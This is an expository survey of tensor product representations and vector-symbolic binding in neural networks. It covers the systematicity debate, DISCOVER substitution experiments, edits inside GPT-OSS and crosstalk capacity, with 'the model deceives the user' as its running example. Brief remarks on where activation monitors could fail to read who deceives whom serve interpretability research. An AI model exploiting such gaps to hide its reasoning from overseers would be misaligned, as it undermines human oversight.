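A trained network has no reason to lay out its activations as a neat table of products. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper whose authors include Smolensky, therefore allow for a linear map W and a constant vector b:

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W can rotate, stretch or compress the table into an activation h of any width. A few lines of algebra show that this form is closely related to the sum Ax + By in the previous section, where each position had its own matrix, though the two look quite different.

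Each entry of W multiplies one product of a filler entry and a role entry. Write Wₖᵢⱼ for the weight that connects the product fᵢrⱼ to entry k of the output. Then

[W(f ⊗ r)]ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wₖᵢⱼ fᵢ rⱼ = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Wₖᵢⱼ rⱼ) fᵢ

The part in brackets no longer involves the filler. For a given role it is just a matrix, so

W(f ⊗ r) = A(r) f, where A(r) = r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + … + rₘWₘ

Here Wⱼ is the part of W that acts on products containing the role's jth entry. In the worked example, A(deceiver) is W₁ and A(deceived) is 0.6W₁ + 0.8W₂. A linearly transformed tensor product is therefore a position-matrix model in which each matrix depends linearly on the role vector.

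Conversely, any position-matrix model is a transformed tensor product with as many role dimensions as positions. Given any list of position matrices, one can choose the role vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and set W₁ to the first matrix, W₂ to the second, and so on. The role vectors constrain the matrices only when there are fewer role dimensions than roles. With 20 roles in five dimensions, for example, all 20 matrices have to be weighted sums of the same five.

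Fillers raise a similar issue. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, W can assign an unrelated vector to each pair, such as "doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient", and the formula becomes a lookup table that can match any additive code. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to have a separate concept for each pair, because a model would have to learn a very large vocabulary. With 10,000 fillers and 20 roles, it would need 200,000 separate vectors, while the tensor product formula needs 10,020 vectors and one shared map.

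A close fit to the activations used for fitting is therefore weak evidence of tensor product structure. Accurate prediction of pairs left out of the fitting would be better evidence, since a lookup table has no entry for them. Even accurate predictions would not guarantee exact unbinding, because W loses some differences between tables if it compresses them into fewer dimensions. A codebook might still identify the right filler if there are few possible fillers and their vectors are far enough apart.

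### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin objected to early versions of Smolensky's proposal in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). *Language of Thought*, Aydede's 1997 analysis of the dispute, quotes their definition of a classical constituent, under which one expression is a constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, writing "John loves Mary" always involves writing "John". By contrast, the vector S in the worked example consists of the numbers 1, 0, 1.2 and 1.6, and the user's vector, (0, 2), does not appear among them. The model's vector, (1, 0), matches the top row, but only by coincidence.

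Fodor and McLaughlin then argued that the parts can't explain what the network does, because something that doesn't occur can't cause anything. If the vectors for the model and the user are absent from S, no process that operates on S can respond to them. Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to say that S has constituents in an extended sense, but they thought that S only represents a structure and does not have one.

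Smolensky's reply, as Guarini presents it, is that a network with distributed representations and nonlinear units does not merely implement a language of thought. When a computer runs a program written in a high-level language, the program describes the computation completely and exactly, and the machine code merely implements it. In the network, only the description of individual units is complete and exact. A description in terms of fillers and roles can be roughly right and useful, but it leaves out part of what happens, even when the hardware works perfectly. Guarini adds that a more complete lower-level description doesn't show that the higher-level representations have no causal power.

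The linear operations on trees also count against the causal argument. The matrix that extracts the right branch gives "lockable" for one reading of "unlockable" and "able" for the other, so its output depends on the tree's structure, even though it doesn't first find a separate copy of any part. Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin never argue that such processing requires explicit parts, beyond asking in effect how else it could work, and he considers the question more or less empirical. He also thinks that a network which succeeded without explicit parts would still have a language of thought, of a new kind. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a thesis on honeybee navigation, sides with the classical view on the grounds that what happens next in a connectionist network depends on the activity of individual units, and no operation applies to symbols as such.

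Fodor and McLaughlin had two further objections. One was that a vector has no unique decomposition. The S of the worked example is also equal to

(1, 1.2) ⊗ (1, 0) + (0, 1.6) ⊗ (0, 1)

which has different fillers and partly different roles. Guarini replies that every system needs to know how to divide its representations. Even a classical system has to split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In a tensor product network, the designer fixes the fillers and roles, so there is a correct way to take S apart.

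The other objection was that connectionism permits systematicity without requiring it. Someone could just as well build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent some unrelated sentence. Guarini accepts this about networks in general, but points out that the tensor product architecture guarantees systematicity, because the same multiplication and addition work for any filler in any role.

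Neither of Guarini's replies applies directly to language models, because no designer specified roles or a binding operation for them. Researchers have to find a decomposition and show that it is better than the alternatives, and any guarantee of systematicity has to come from what training produces in a particular architecture.

### An experiment on the parts

An experiment could test whether the supposed parts of an activation make a difference to what a network does. Suppose an activation represents the model deceiving the user. A researcher could exchange the two fillers by adding

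W[(user − model) ⊗ deceiver + (model − user) ⊗ deceived]

and let the network continue. If the network used this structure, it should answer questions about who deceived whom as if the original sentence had been the other way round, and its other answers should stay the same. An edit of equal size in an arbitrary direction should not have this effect. The researcher should also try fillers in roles where the fitting procedure never saw them, to rule out a lookup table.

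McCoy and colleagues report an edit of this kind. They changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from the subject's adjective to the object's adjective, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The next section examines their experiments and earlier ones.

Applying such results to Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is an inference. A successful edit would be evidence that a filler-role pair can make a causal difference without occurring as a separate symbol, at least if a cause is something whose alteration changes the outcome. A classicist could reply that the edit altered the activity of many units, and that those units caused the outcome. That reply is more about what should count as a cause than about whether the network is sensitive to structure.

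### Choosing the roles

The formalism specifies how to bind fillers to roles, but not what the roles are. In "the model deceives the user", the role of "model" could be second word, grammatical subject, deceiver, or word before "deceives". Smolensky treats this choice as one of the settings of the method. He compares roles based on absolute position with roles based on neighbouring items. An earlier network had used neighbour-based roles to learn the past tense of English verbs, giving the vowel of "weed" the role "between w and d". These roles are useful for this task because the form of the ending depends on the sound just before it, wherever that sound falls in the word. However, they can't distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because both strings produce the same set of filler-role pairs.

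The choice matters even more when one vector holds several facts. Suppose the model deceives the user and the auditor deceives the developer. Adding the two representations, and leaving out the verb, gives

(model + auditor) ⊗ deceiver + (user + developer) ⊗ deceived

The sum would be the same if the model deceived the developer and the auditor deceived the user. Unbinding still correctly returns both deceivers together, but the sum doesn't show who deceived whom. Smolensky makes the same point with pairs of letters, where "ab" plus "cd" equals "ad" plus "cb". More specific roles, such as "deceiver of the user", solve the problem. They amount to binding the relation and both participants in one product, deceive ⊗ model ⊗ user, which has 27 million entries if each vector has 300.

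Many simple sentences can't be used to tell which of the proposed roles a language model uses. If every sentence in an experiment follows the pattern of "the model deceives the user", roles based on word order, grammar and meaning assign the fillers identically, so they fit equally well. Sentences such as "the user is deceived by the model" separate roles based on meaning from the other two, because the first noun and subject is now the one deceived. A readout fitted only to the simpler sentences might have learned the role of subject, and would then label the user as the deceiver in the passive sentence.

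## Testing trained networks for tensor product structure

Ordinary neural networks don't have tensor products built in, so only experiments can show whether training produces them. The main method is DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). A researcher guesses which fillers and roles an activation contains, fits the transformed tensor product formula to many activations, and checks whether the network still works when the formula's output replaces the original activations.

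### Fitting and substituting

McCoy and colleagues explain the method with a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder reads the list and compresses it into a vector of 64 numbers. A decoder then writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles. The fillers here are the letters, and there are several plausible choices of role.
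2. Set up a tensor product encoder, a small model that computes W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. In this experiment each filler and role vector has 20 entries, so W compresses a table of 400 numbers into 64.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the output is as close as possible to the network's own vector for the same list. The network itself doesn't change.
4. On new lists, give the tensor product encoder's output to the network's decoder and count how often it writes the entire correct answer. This share is the substitution accuracy.

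The last step is necessary because a small numerical error could destroy the information that the decoder uses, and a large one might not affect the decoder.

The main role schemes assign these roles to the list Q M Z C:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth |
| From the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
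| Both ends | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

Substitution accuracy with roles from both ends was at least 99.98% in all ten copies of the reversing network. Roles from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense because the decoder has to write the last letter first. The bag of words and roles from the left both did poorly.

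The formula could have failed to fit. With roles from the left, for example, it requires the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, to equal the vector for V M Z. A network can in principle give every list an unrelated vector, and then no choice of W would make the formula fit.

### Digit lists, commands and early sentence encoders

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and applied it to recurrent networks (RNNs), which read one item at a time and update a single vector. For networks that copied lists of digits, substitution accuracy was over 99% with roles counted from both ends, 87% from the left and 11% from the right. None of the six role schemes they tried fitted networks that read the list in both directions. Those networks copied only 83% of lists correctly, so they may never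 have learned a reliable code for order.

The task made a large difference. A bag of words gave a substitution accuracy of 0% for the copying network but 89% for one that sorted digits into ascending order, a task that doesn't depend on their original order. Networks seem to encode structure only when the task requires it. This may explain the weaker results for four encoders of English sentences, where a bag of words fitted almost as well as any structured scheme. The encoders' training tasks included predicting the sentiment of film reviews, which a system can do fairly well from word content alone.

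In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) removed the need to guess the roles by training a second network to read each input and give every word a mixture of up to 50 learned role vectors. They tested this on a recurrent network that translated commands into actions, for example turning "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The best hand-made scheme reached a substitution accuracy of 44%, while the learned roles reached 95%, or 92% when each word had to have exactly one role.

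A network that assigns roles could do much of the computation through its assignments, so it matters that Soulos and colleagues could also state them as rules. For instance, one role was reserved for the word "and", and another marked the last word of a subcommand before "after". The rules predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of test commands. But when they applied the method to the four sentence encoders, they again found no evidence of compositional structure.

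### Comparing role schemes

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues extended the letter experiments to four kinds of network and three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving letters from the two ends of the list. One kind was a transformer whose decoder could see only one of the encoder's vectors, because an ordinary transformer can keep each letter in its own vector and so might solve these tasks without composing anything. Roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list had an average substitution accuracy above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

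Flexibility doesn't explain these results, although a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. Neighbour roles always did worse than roles from both ends, even though they give the formula many more adjustable numbers. There are 729 possible neighbour roles (27 × 27, counting the edge of the list as a neighbour) and only 21 roles from both ends.

The comparison is less informative about which roles a network uses, because a richer role scheme can reproduce a simpler one. Suppose a network encodes only each item's position from the left. A scheme that defines roles by position from both ends will fit the network perfectly if it assigns the same vector to "second of three" and "second of four", even though the network's code ignores length. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they aimed to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify the simplest one.

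### Word order at the full stop

A transformer has an activation for every token at every layer, so applying the method to a language model requires choosing which ones to fit. McCoy and colleagues used the activation at the full stop, the first token whose activation can depend on the complete sentence. They studied seven models with public weights, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at five layers each.

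McCoy and colleagues first trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's activation. It correctly reconstructed all simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", usually more than 85% of short lists of nouns, and typically more than half of a set of complex sentences with passives and subordinate clauses. They then fitted tensor product encoders to the same activations and gave the transformer the encoders' output instead.

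On the lists, 12 roles based on a word's position counted from both ends did better than 301 roles that identified each noun by the word before it. On the complex sentences, the roles counted from both ends clearly did better than syntactic roles, which describe a word's place in a grammatical analysis of the sentence. This result suggests that the activation at the full stop after "the user is deceived by the model" would mainly encode "user" as the second of seven words rather than as the grammatical subject. A monitor that read only this activation would still have to work out who deceived whom. The test favours word order to some extent, because the reader had to reproduce the words in order. The language model might use the same activation for something else.

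Surprisingly, the reader often did better with the formula's output than with the real activations. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of the complex sentences from the formula's output and 71% from the activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the activations are noisy versions of a tensor product and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula also has an advantage: it receives the correct words and positions, so its output can include a word that the language model's activation has lost. The result suggests that the reader relies on tensor product structure, but not that the activations contain everything in the formula's output.

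### Six tasks inside GPT-OSS

Because a newly trained reader can't show what the language model itself uses, McCoy and colleagues substituted the formula's output into GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it performed six tasks. The tasks were solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 * 3, choosing the conclusion of a syllogism, predicting the output of a short Python program, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Without the substitution, the model solved 76% of the syllogisms and about 94% or more of the problems in each of the other tasks.

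At all 25 layers, the researchers replaced the activations for every part of the input that varied between problems, then let the model write its answer. In the most successful scheme, each token's activation encoded that token and every token before it. Each role combined the places of two tokens, such as "subject noun, as represented at the object's adjective", so an earlier word could affect different later words in different ways. Accuracy with this scheme was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Schemes in which each activation encoded only its own token did worse, so a single activation seems to hold several filler-role pairs.

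The researchers wrote a parsing program for each task to assign the roles. In the Python task, a role could be "second letter in the list that is the value of x". To assign this role, the program must first match each list to its variable. The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can finish the task when its activations hold this information in tensor product form. How the model gets the information from the text is a separate question. McCoy and colleagues compare it to asking how a feather grows, rather than how a complete feather is structured.

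The inputs were also much tidier than ordinary text. The sentences came from a small grammar, and the prompts contained worked examples. Nobody has a parser that lists the relevant roles in a real conversation in advance. Learning the roles might solve this, but Soulos and colleagues tested that only on networks that encode a whole input in one vector.

### Moving an adjective

Replacing all of an activation doesn't show that its supposed parts matter individually. Soulos and colleagues had introduced a test of the parts, which they called constituent surgery, and McCoy and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS. To make "polite" describe the subject instead of the object, they added

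W[polite ⊗ (subject adjective − object adjective)]

to the activations. They made an edit of this kind at every token and layer where the fitted formula implied that the activation should change. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked for the present tense, the model should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists".

It behaved as predicted in 98% of such cases. Moving a relative clause worked 96% of the time, even though a verb in the clause sometimes had to switch between singular and plural to agree with its new noun. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Edits can also change a filler. In −2 + 3 * −4, replacing 3 with 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this one worked 98% of the time. The success rate averaged 90.3% over 31 kinds of edit.

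McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits only at the affected words' own tokens. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. So a word's identity seems to be concentrated at its own token, while information about its role is spread over several. A monitor that reads one token at a time might therefore detect the word "user" but not whether the user is the deceiver.

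On the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed the sentence's grammatical structure usually worked, while edits that followed only its word order usually failed. So GPT-OSS uses grammatical structure when a task depends on it, even though word order gave the better fit at the full stop.

These results count against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything. The model responds as if a word had moved, although the edit inserts no separate symbol.

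Role edits are stronger evidence than filler edits. A transformer has a token for "polite" whenever the sentence contains the word, and since local filler edits nearly suffice, a classicist could argue that this token is a constituent in the classical sense. The same argument doesn't work for role edits, because no token stands for "subject adjective". A classicist who thinks only individual units have causal effects would also have to explain why a formula about fillers and roles predicts the effect of changing thousands of units at once.

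Because the edits fail 10% of the time, McCoy and colleagues also side with Smolensky's view that neural networks only approximate symbol systems. The failures are weak evidence for this, because slightly wrong filler vectors or badly chosen roles would cause failures even in a network that implemented symbols exactly.

### Pairs left out of the fitting

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the fitted formula was more than a lookup table by leaving certain filler-role pairs out of the fitting. For example, they fitted the tensor product encoder without any lists that had C in third place, then used it to predict the network's vectors for such lists. If a network had no systematic way to combine fillers with roles, an encoder fitted to it could at best match the leftover letters to the leftover places at random. With three new pairs in a list, a random match would be right one time in six.

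The fitted formula did much better than guessing on lists and sentences with several new filler-role pairs. This held for every letter network except the transformer that interleaved letters, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also built artificial models with known codes and tested the formula on them. It generalised to new pairs only when the code combined fillers and roles systematically.

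However, these pairs were in the networks' own training data, so the results concern only how networks represent familiar combinations. Networks often do badly with unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues cite networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and then made errors when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce a systematic code only for the combinations it covers. If so, these networks fall short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, which extends to unfamiliar combinations.

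### Analogies, probes and autoencoders from one formula

If activations are transformed tensor products, it should be possible to derive several standard tools from a single fitted encoder. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation between activations that the encoder accounts for. R² was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and 0.64 to 0.74 for activations at the full stop in three language models.

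They derived the tools as follows:

- **Analogies.** Changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" should always add W[(lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject], whatever the verb and object are. Analogies that used this calculated difference were at least as accurate as analogies that used differences between real activations.
- **Linear probes.** Approximately undoing W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with each filler vector are all linear steps, so together they make a probe that needs no training of its own. On the embedding model EmbeddingGemma this probe identified 100% of subjects, and a trained probe identified 99.8%. On ModernBERT the figures were 90% and 99%.
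- **Sparse autoencoders.** The same steps give a detector for any single pair, such as "actor as subject". An SAE with one such feature for each of the 159 possible pairs reconstructed activations with an R² of 0.92 to 0.99. On average, a feature's reading was higher for a sentence that contained its pair than for one that didn't at least 95% of the time.

The SAE scores are less impressive than they look because they measure how well the activations can be rebuilt from the SAE's features, which is easier than predicting them from the sentence. For the language models, the constructed SAEs reached an R² of 0.98 or more, although the formula they came from had reached only 0.64 to 0.74. An SAE receives the activation it has to reconstruct and can give each feature any positive weight, while the tensor product encoder receives only the words and treats each pair as either present or absent.

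The vectors were also large enough that they could have worked as a lookup table. The filler vectors had at least 128 entries for 82 words, and the role vectors had four entries for three roles. Any code that adds one vector per pair would produce the same kinds of analogies, probes and SAE features. The best evidence of binding is again a test with new pairs. Zhang and McCoy held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and R² for the embedding models fell only slightly, from 0.97 on familiar pairs to 0.95 on sentences with new ones. They didn't repeat this test on the language models, so the evidence for those models comes from McCoy and colleagues' experiments.

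### How much the patching correlations mean

Zhang and McCoy also derived activation patching. In one prompt, a linguist will see a student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist". In another prompt, the subject is an actor. Ordinary patching copies an activation from the first prompt into the second. The constructed version uses the fitted formula to calculate the difference between the two activations. They compared the two methods' effects at every layer and at 14 token positions, and found correlations of 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

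Patching most of these positions barely changes the answer, and two methods that both have almost no effect at a position will agree there. The effect comes mainly from the subject's token in early layers and from the last token in late layers. Suppose that one position in 14 has an effect of 1 under ordinary patching and that the others have none under either method. If the constructed method gave 0.8 at half of the effective positions and 1 at the other half, the correlation would still be 0.993. A correlation above 0.99 could therefore hide substantial disagreement at the positions where patching has an effect.

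The average errors, which range from 0.0005 to 0.0014 over all positions, are more informative. Even if the entire error fell on one position in 14, it would average only 0.007 to 0.019 there, which is small compared with an effect of 1. So the two methods probably agree closely at the positions that matter.

It is less clear what this agreement implies about binding. The two prompts differ only in which noun is the subject, so a lookup table with separate entries for "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" would predict the same difference. Swapping the subject and object would be a harder test, especially with nouns the encoder had never seen in their new roles.

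### Order stored as magnitude

Some networks store order in a way that no linear probe can decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks of different sizes to repeat up to nine symbols. They expected each position to have its own subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. The largest networks worked this way. The smallest used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of the vector. The paper calls this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

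For a miniature example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1 and the second by 0.1:

| String | Vector | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| bb | (0, 1.1) | b |
| ba | (0.1, 1) | a |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | b |
| aa | (1.1, 0) | a |

The larger entry gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's vector leaves the second, so a decoder can recover the whole string. But the four points lie on a straight line, and the second symbol alternates along it. A linear probe can divide the line at only one place, so it can't separate the strings that end in a from those that end in b.

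Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by editing the networks' vectors and checking whether the output changed as intended:

| Edit | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Rescaled symbol vector (onion) | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Using magnitudes suited the smallest networks, which had only 64 dimensions. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would require about 300 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30.

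Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can capture structures of this kind. In one of their recurrent networks, which reversed lists, a linear probe identified the first item only 59% of the time, but a tensor product encoder reached a substitution accuracy of 99.96%. The algebra supports their reply, because the two roles in the miniature example are the numbers 1 and 0.1, and the vector for "ab" is a ⊗ 1 + b ⊗ 0.1. The onion edit adds a rescaled difference between two symbols, which is the same as changing a filler.

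However, exact linear unbinding requires linearly independent roles, and two roles that are single numbers can't be linearly independent. So the reply defends the tensor product formula but not the linear methods for reading it. If a probe fails to find who is deceiving whom, the activation might still contain the answer in a form that takes several steps to extract.

Whether large language models use such codes is unknown. Csordás and colleagues point out that these models must fit an enormous number of features into a fairly small residual stream, which might favour this kind of compression. They also note that an onion code only suits reading items in order or in reverse, whereas language models often need to look up one item directly. Zhang and McCoy's linear probes worked well on the language models they tested, but only on sentences with three roles, where a model has little need to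 save space.

McCoy and colleagues note that all the major binding schemes in the vector-symbolic tradition are special cases of the transformed tensor product. DISCOVER should therefore be able to fit a network that uses any of them, but we can't tell from a good fit which scheme the network uses, or how many pairs it can store before crosstalk makes them unreadable.

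## Binding in vectors of fixed width: capacity and factoring

Tensor products grow with every level of a tree. Plate, Kanerva and Gayler avoided this growth by binding two vectors into a third of the same width. But unbinding then returns the right filler plus noise, which grows with the number of items in the sum.

### Three compressed products

Plate's method, circular convolution, adds up entries of the tensor product. For two vectors x and y with n entries, the tensor product is a table with xᵢyⱼ in row i and column j. If the numbering starts at 0 and wraps around from n − 1 back to 0, entry k of the convolution is the sum of all table entries whose row and column numbers add up to k:

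(x ⊛ y)ₖ = Σᵢ xᵢ yₖ₋ᵢ

For "dog" (2, 2, 1) and "cat" (3, 1, 0), the first entry is 2·3 + 2·0 + 1·1 = 7, and the result is (7, 8, 5). Plate used random vectors instead of word counts. Given x and the result, his unbinding operation recovers y only approximately, even when the vector holds a single pair.

Kanerva used long vectors of zeros and ones and combined them with XOR, which gives 1 where two entries differ and 0 where they match. XOR ignores order, and it turns any vector paired with itself into zeros. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a remedy, which is to rearrange the entries of one vector with a fixed permutation P before binding:

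r = x XOR P(y)

Combining r with P(y) by XOR gives x. Combining r with x and reversing the permutation gives y.

Gayler multiplied vectors of +1s and −1s entry by entry (written ⊙). This is equivalent to XOR, with +1 in place of 0 and −1 in place of 1. Multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so every role vector is its own unbinding vector. In trees, however, this also means that two steps to the left, L ⊙ L, cancel out. Permutations solve this problem too, by giving each level of the tree a different version of L.

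All three operations multiply the filler by a matrix determined by the role, so the transformed tensor product formula covers them.

### Storing who deceives whom

The following example uses Gayler's method to store "the model deceives the user" in eight entries, far fewer than anyone would use in practice.

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| deceiver | (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |
| model | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
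| deceiver ⊙ model | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) |
| deceived | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| user | (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| deceived ⊙ user | (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Sum of the two products | (0, −2, 0, −2, 2, 0, 0, 2) |

To find the deceiver, we multiply the sum by the deceiver vector, which gives (0, −2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0, −2). This is the model's vector plus a leftover term, deceiver ⊙ deceived ⊙ user, that doesn't resemble any filler in the codebook. We then take the inner product of this result with every filler. The model scores 8 and the user scores 0, so the answer is "model". Unbinding with the deceived vector instead gives 8 for the user and 0 for the model.

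Suppose the codebook also contains a vector for an auditor, (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1). The auditor scores 4 for the role of deceiver, half the model's score, although the sentence doesn't mention an auditor. That score comes entirely from crosstalk, and when vectors have only eight entries, a slightly different codebook could produce a wrong answer.

### How crosstalk grows

Let x₁, …, xₖ be random vectors with d entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S be their sum. The score of x₁ is

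⟨S, x₁⟩ = ⟨x₁, x₁⟩ + ⟨x₂, x₁⟩ + … + ⟨xₖ, x₁⟩

The first term is the signal, which equals d because every entry multiplied by itself is 1. Each of the other k − 1 terms is a sum of d random +1s and −1s, so it has mean 0 and variance d. These terms are independent, so together they have variance (k − 1)d and standard deviation √((k − 1)d). The score of a vector that isn't in the sum has no signal term, and its standard deviation is √(kd).

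| d = 1,000 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noise for a stored vector | 95 | 315 |
| Noise for an absent vector | 100 | 316 |

The same numbers apply to bound pairs, since a random filler times a role vector is just another random vector of +1s and −1s.

With 10 pairs, the right filler leads by about ten standard deviations, and a mistake is very unlikely. With 100 pairs it leads by only 3.2. A single competitor will still overtake it just 1.3% of the time, but a large codebook contains many competitors, and the readout fails if any of them gets lucky. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give the chance of a correct answer with D codebook entries as

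P(correct) = ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + s)^(D − 1) dz, where s = √(d/k)

Here z is the noise in the right filler's score, φ is the density of the normal distribution, and Φ(z + s) is the chance that a given competitor scores lower. For d = 1,000 and k = 100, the formula gives these error rates:

| Codebook size | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 74% |

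For k = 10, the error rate stays below one in a million even with a million codebook entries.

A larger vector fixes the problem at a moderate cost. When errors are rare, Frady and colleagues show that the dimension needed for an error rate ε is roughly

d ≈ 4k · [ln(D − 1) − ln(2ε)]

For 100 pairs, a codebook of 10,000 entries and a 1% error rate, the required width is about 5,200 dimensions. Expanding the codebook to a million entries raises this only to about 7,100, whereas doubling the number of pairs doubles the required width.

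### Capacity in theory and in tests

The choice of binding operation makes little difference to these figures. Frady and colleagues derived the same s = √(d/k) for permutations, circular convolution and random rotations, and their simulations matched the theory closely. The distribution of the vectors' entries doesn't matter either once k is large.

They also measured capacity in bits. With 27 symbols (the alphabet and a space), a sum can hold almost 0.4 bits per entry, about four times as much as earlier analyses had suggested. At 1,000 entries, this is as much information as 84 letters carry. However, the maximum occurs when the vector is so full that many letters come out wrong. A single stored item can reach 1 bit per entry, but crosstalk from adding a second item cuts the capacity to about half.

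Other work provides guarantees instead of averages. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2021) bounds the largest overlap between any two vectors in a random codebook. Among m random vectors with d entries, each +1 or −1, the chance that any pair has an absolute cosine of μ or more is at most m² · exp(−μ²d/2). For 10,000 vectors with 4,096 entries, the chance that any of the 50 million pairs has a cosine beyond ±0.11 is less than 1%.

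*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves that the dimension needed to test whether a sum contains a given key-value pair grows in proportion to the number of pairs times a logarithm of the number of symbols. This holds even if the system rounds every entry of the sum to +1 or −1. Counting exactly how many items two sums share takes a larger dimension. The paper's bound for that task grows with the product of the two set sizes, which is 10,000 for two sets of 100 items.

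When vectors are added together, rounding is safe only after the last addition. Clarkson and colleagues show that if a system rounds after every addition, the result after r vectors agrees with the first vector in a fraction 1/2 + 1/2ʳ of its entries. For ten vectors this is 50.1%, which is practically chance. Adding all ten before rounding gives 62%, which is easy to detect in 1,000 entries.

Schlegel and colleagues compared vector-symbolic architectures and found that the usable codebook grows exponentially with the dimension, as the formula above predicts. Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) later tested 14 such architectures in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, using sums of up to 1,000 pairs and as many codebook entries as pairs. At 1,000 pairs, the best architecture retrieved the right filler 13% of the time with 4,096-dimensional vectors and 36% with 8,100-dimensional vectors. Frady and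 colleagues' integral gives 12.5% and 35.6% for these cases, so eight years of new binding operations have barely raised the limit.

Yes-or-no questions are much easier. With 4,096 entries, the best architecture was 93% accurate at determining whether a particular pair was in the sum. This suggests that overseers may be able to check one hypothesis, such as "the model is the deceiver", even when a vector is too crowded for an open search to reveal the deceiver. But checking a thousand hypotheses at that accuracy would produce dozens of false alarms.

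### Recursive tensor memories

Pence and colleagues also propose a compromise between tensor products and fixed-width binding. Each filler consists of p vectors with d entries each. Each context, meaning a combination of roles such as "subject of the third sentence", has its own set of directions. To bind a filler to a context, the system does the following:

1. Remove from each of the p vectors any part that lies along the context's directions.
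2. Rescale the p results to length 1.
3. Take their tensor product, which has dᵖ entries, and add it to the memory.

A deeper structure adds directions to remove but no entries, so the memory doesn't grow with depth. To test whether a pair is stored, one binds the candidate pair the same way and takes its inner product with the memory. A stored pair scores 1 on average, and N stored pairs create noise with standard deviation √((N − 1)/dᵖ).

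With d = 200 and p = 2, the memory retrieved the right filler from 1,000 pairs 99.8% of the time. It needed about a ninth of the storage of the best 4,096-entry architecture. The saving comes from the codebook, where each filler takes 400 numbers instead of 4,096. The memory itself is larger, with 40,000 entries, and Pence and colleagues acknowledge that at equal memory size the older architectures hold slightly more. So the method would not let a fixed-width residual stream hold more pairs, though a network might save parameters by storing its fillers this way.

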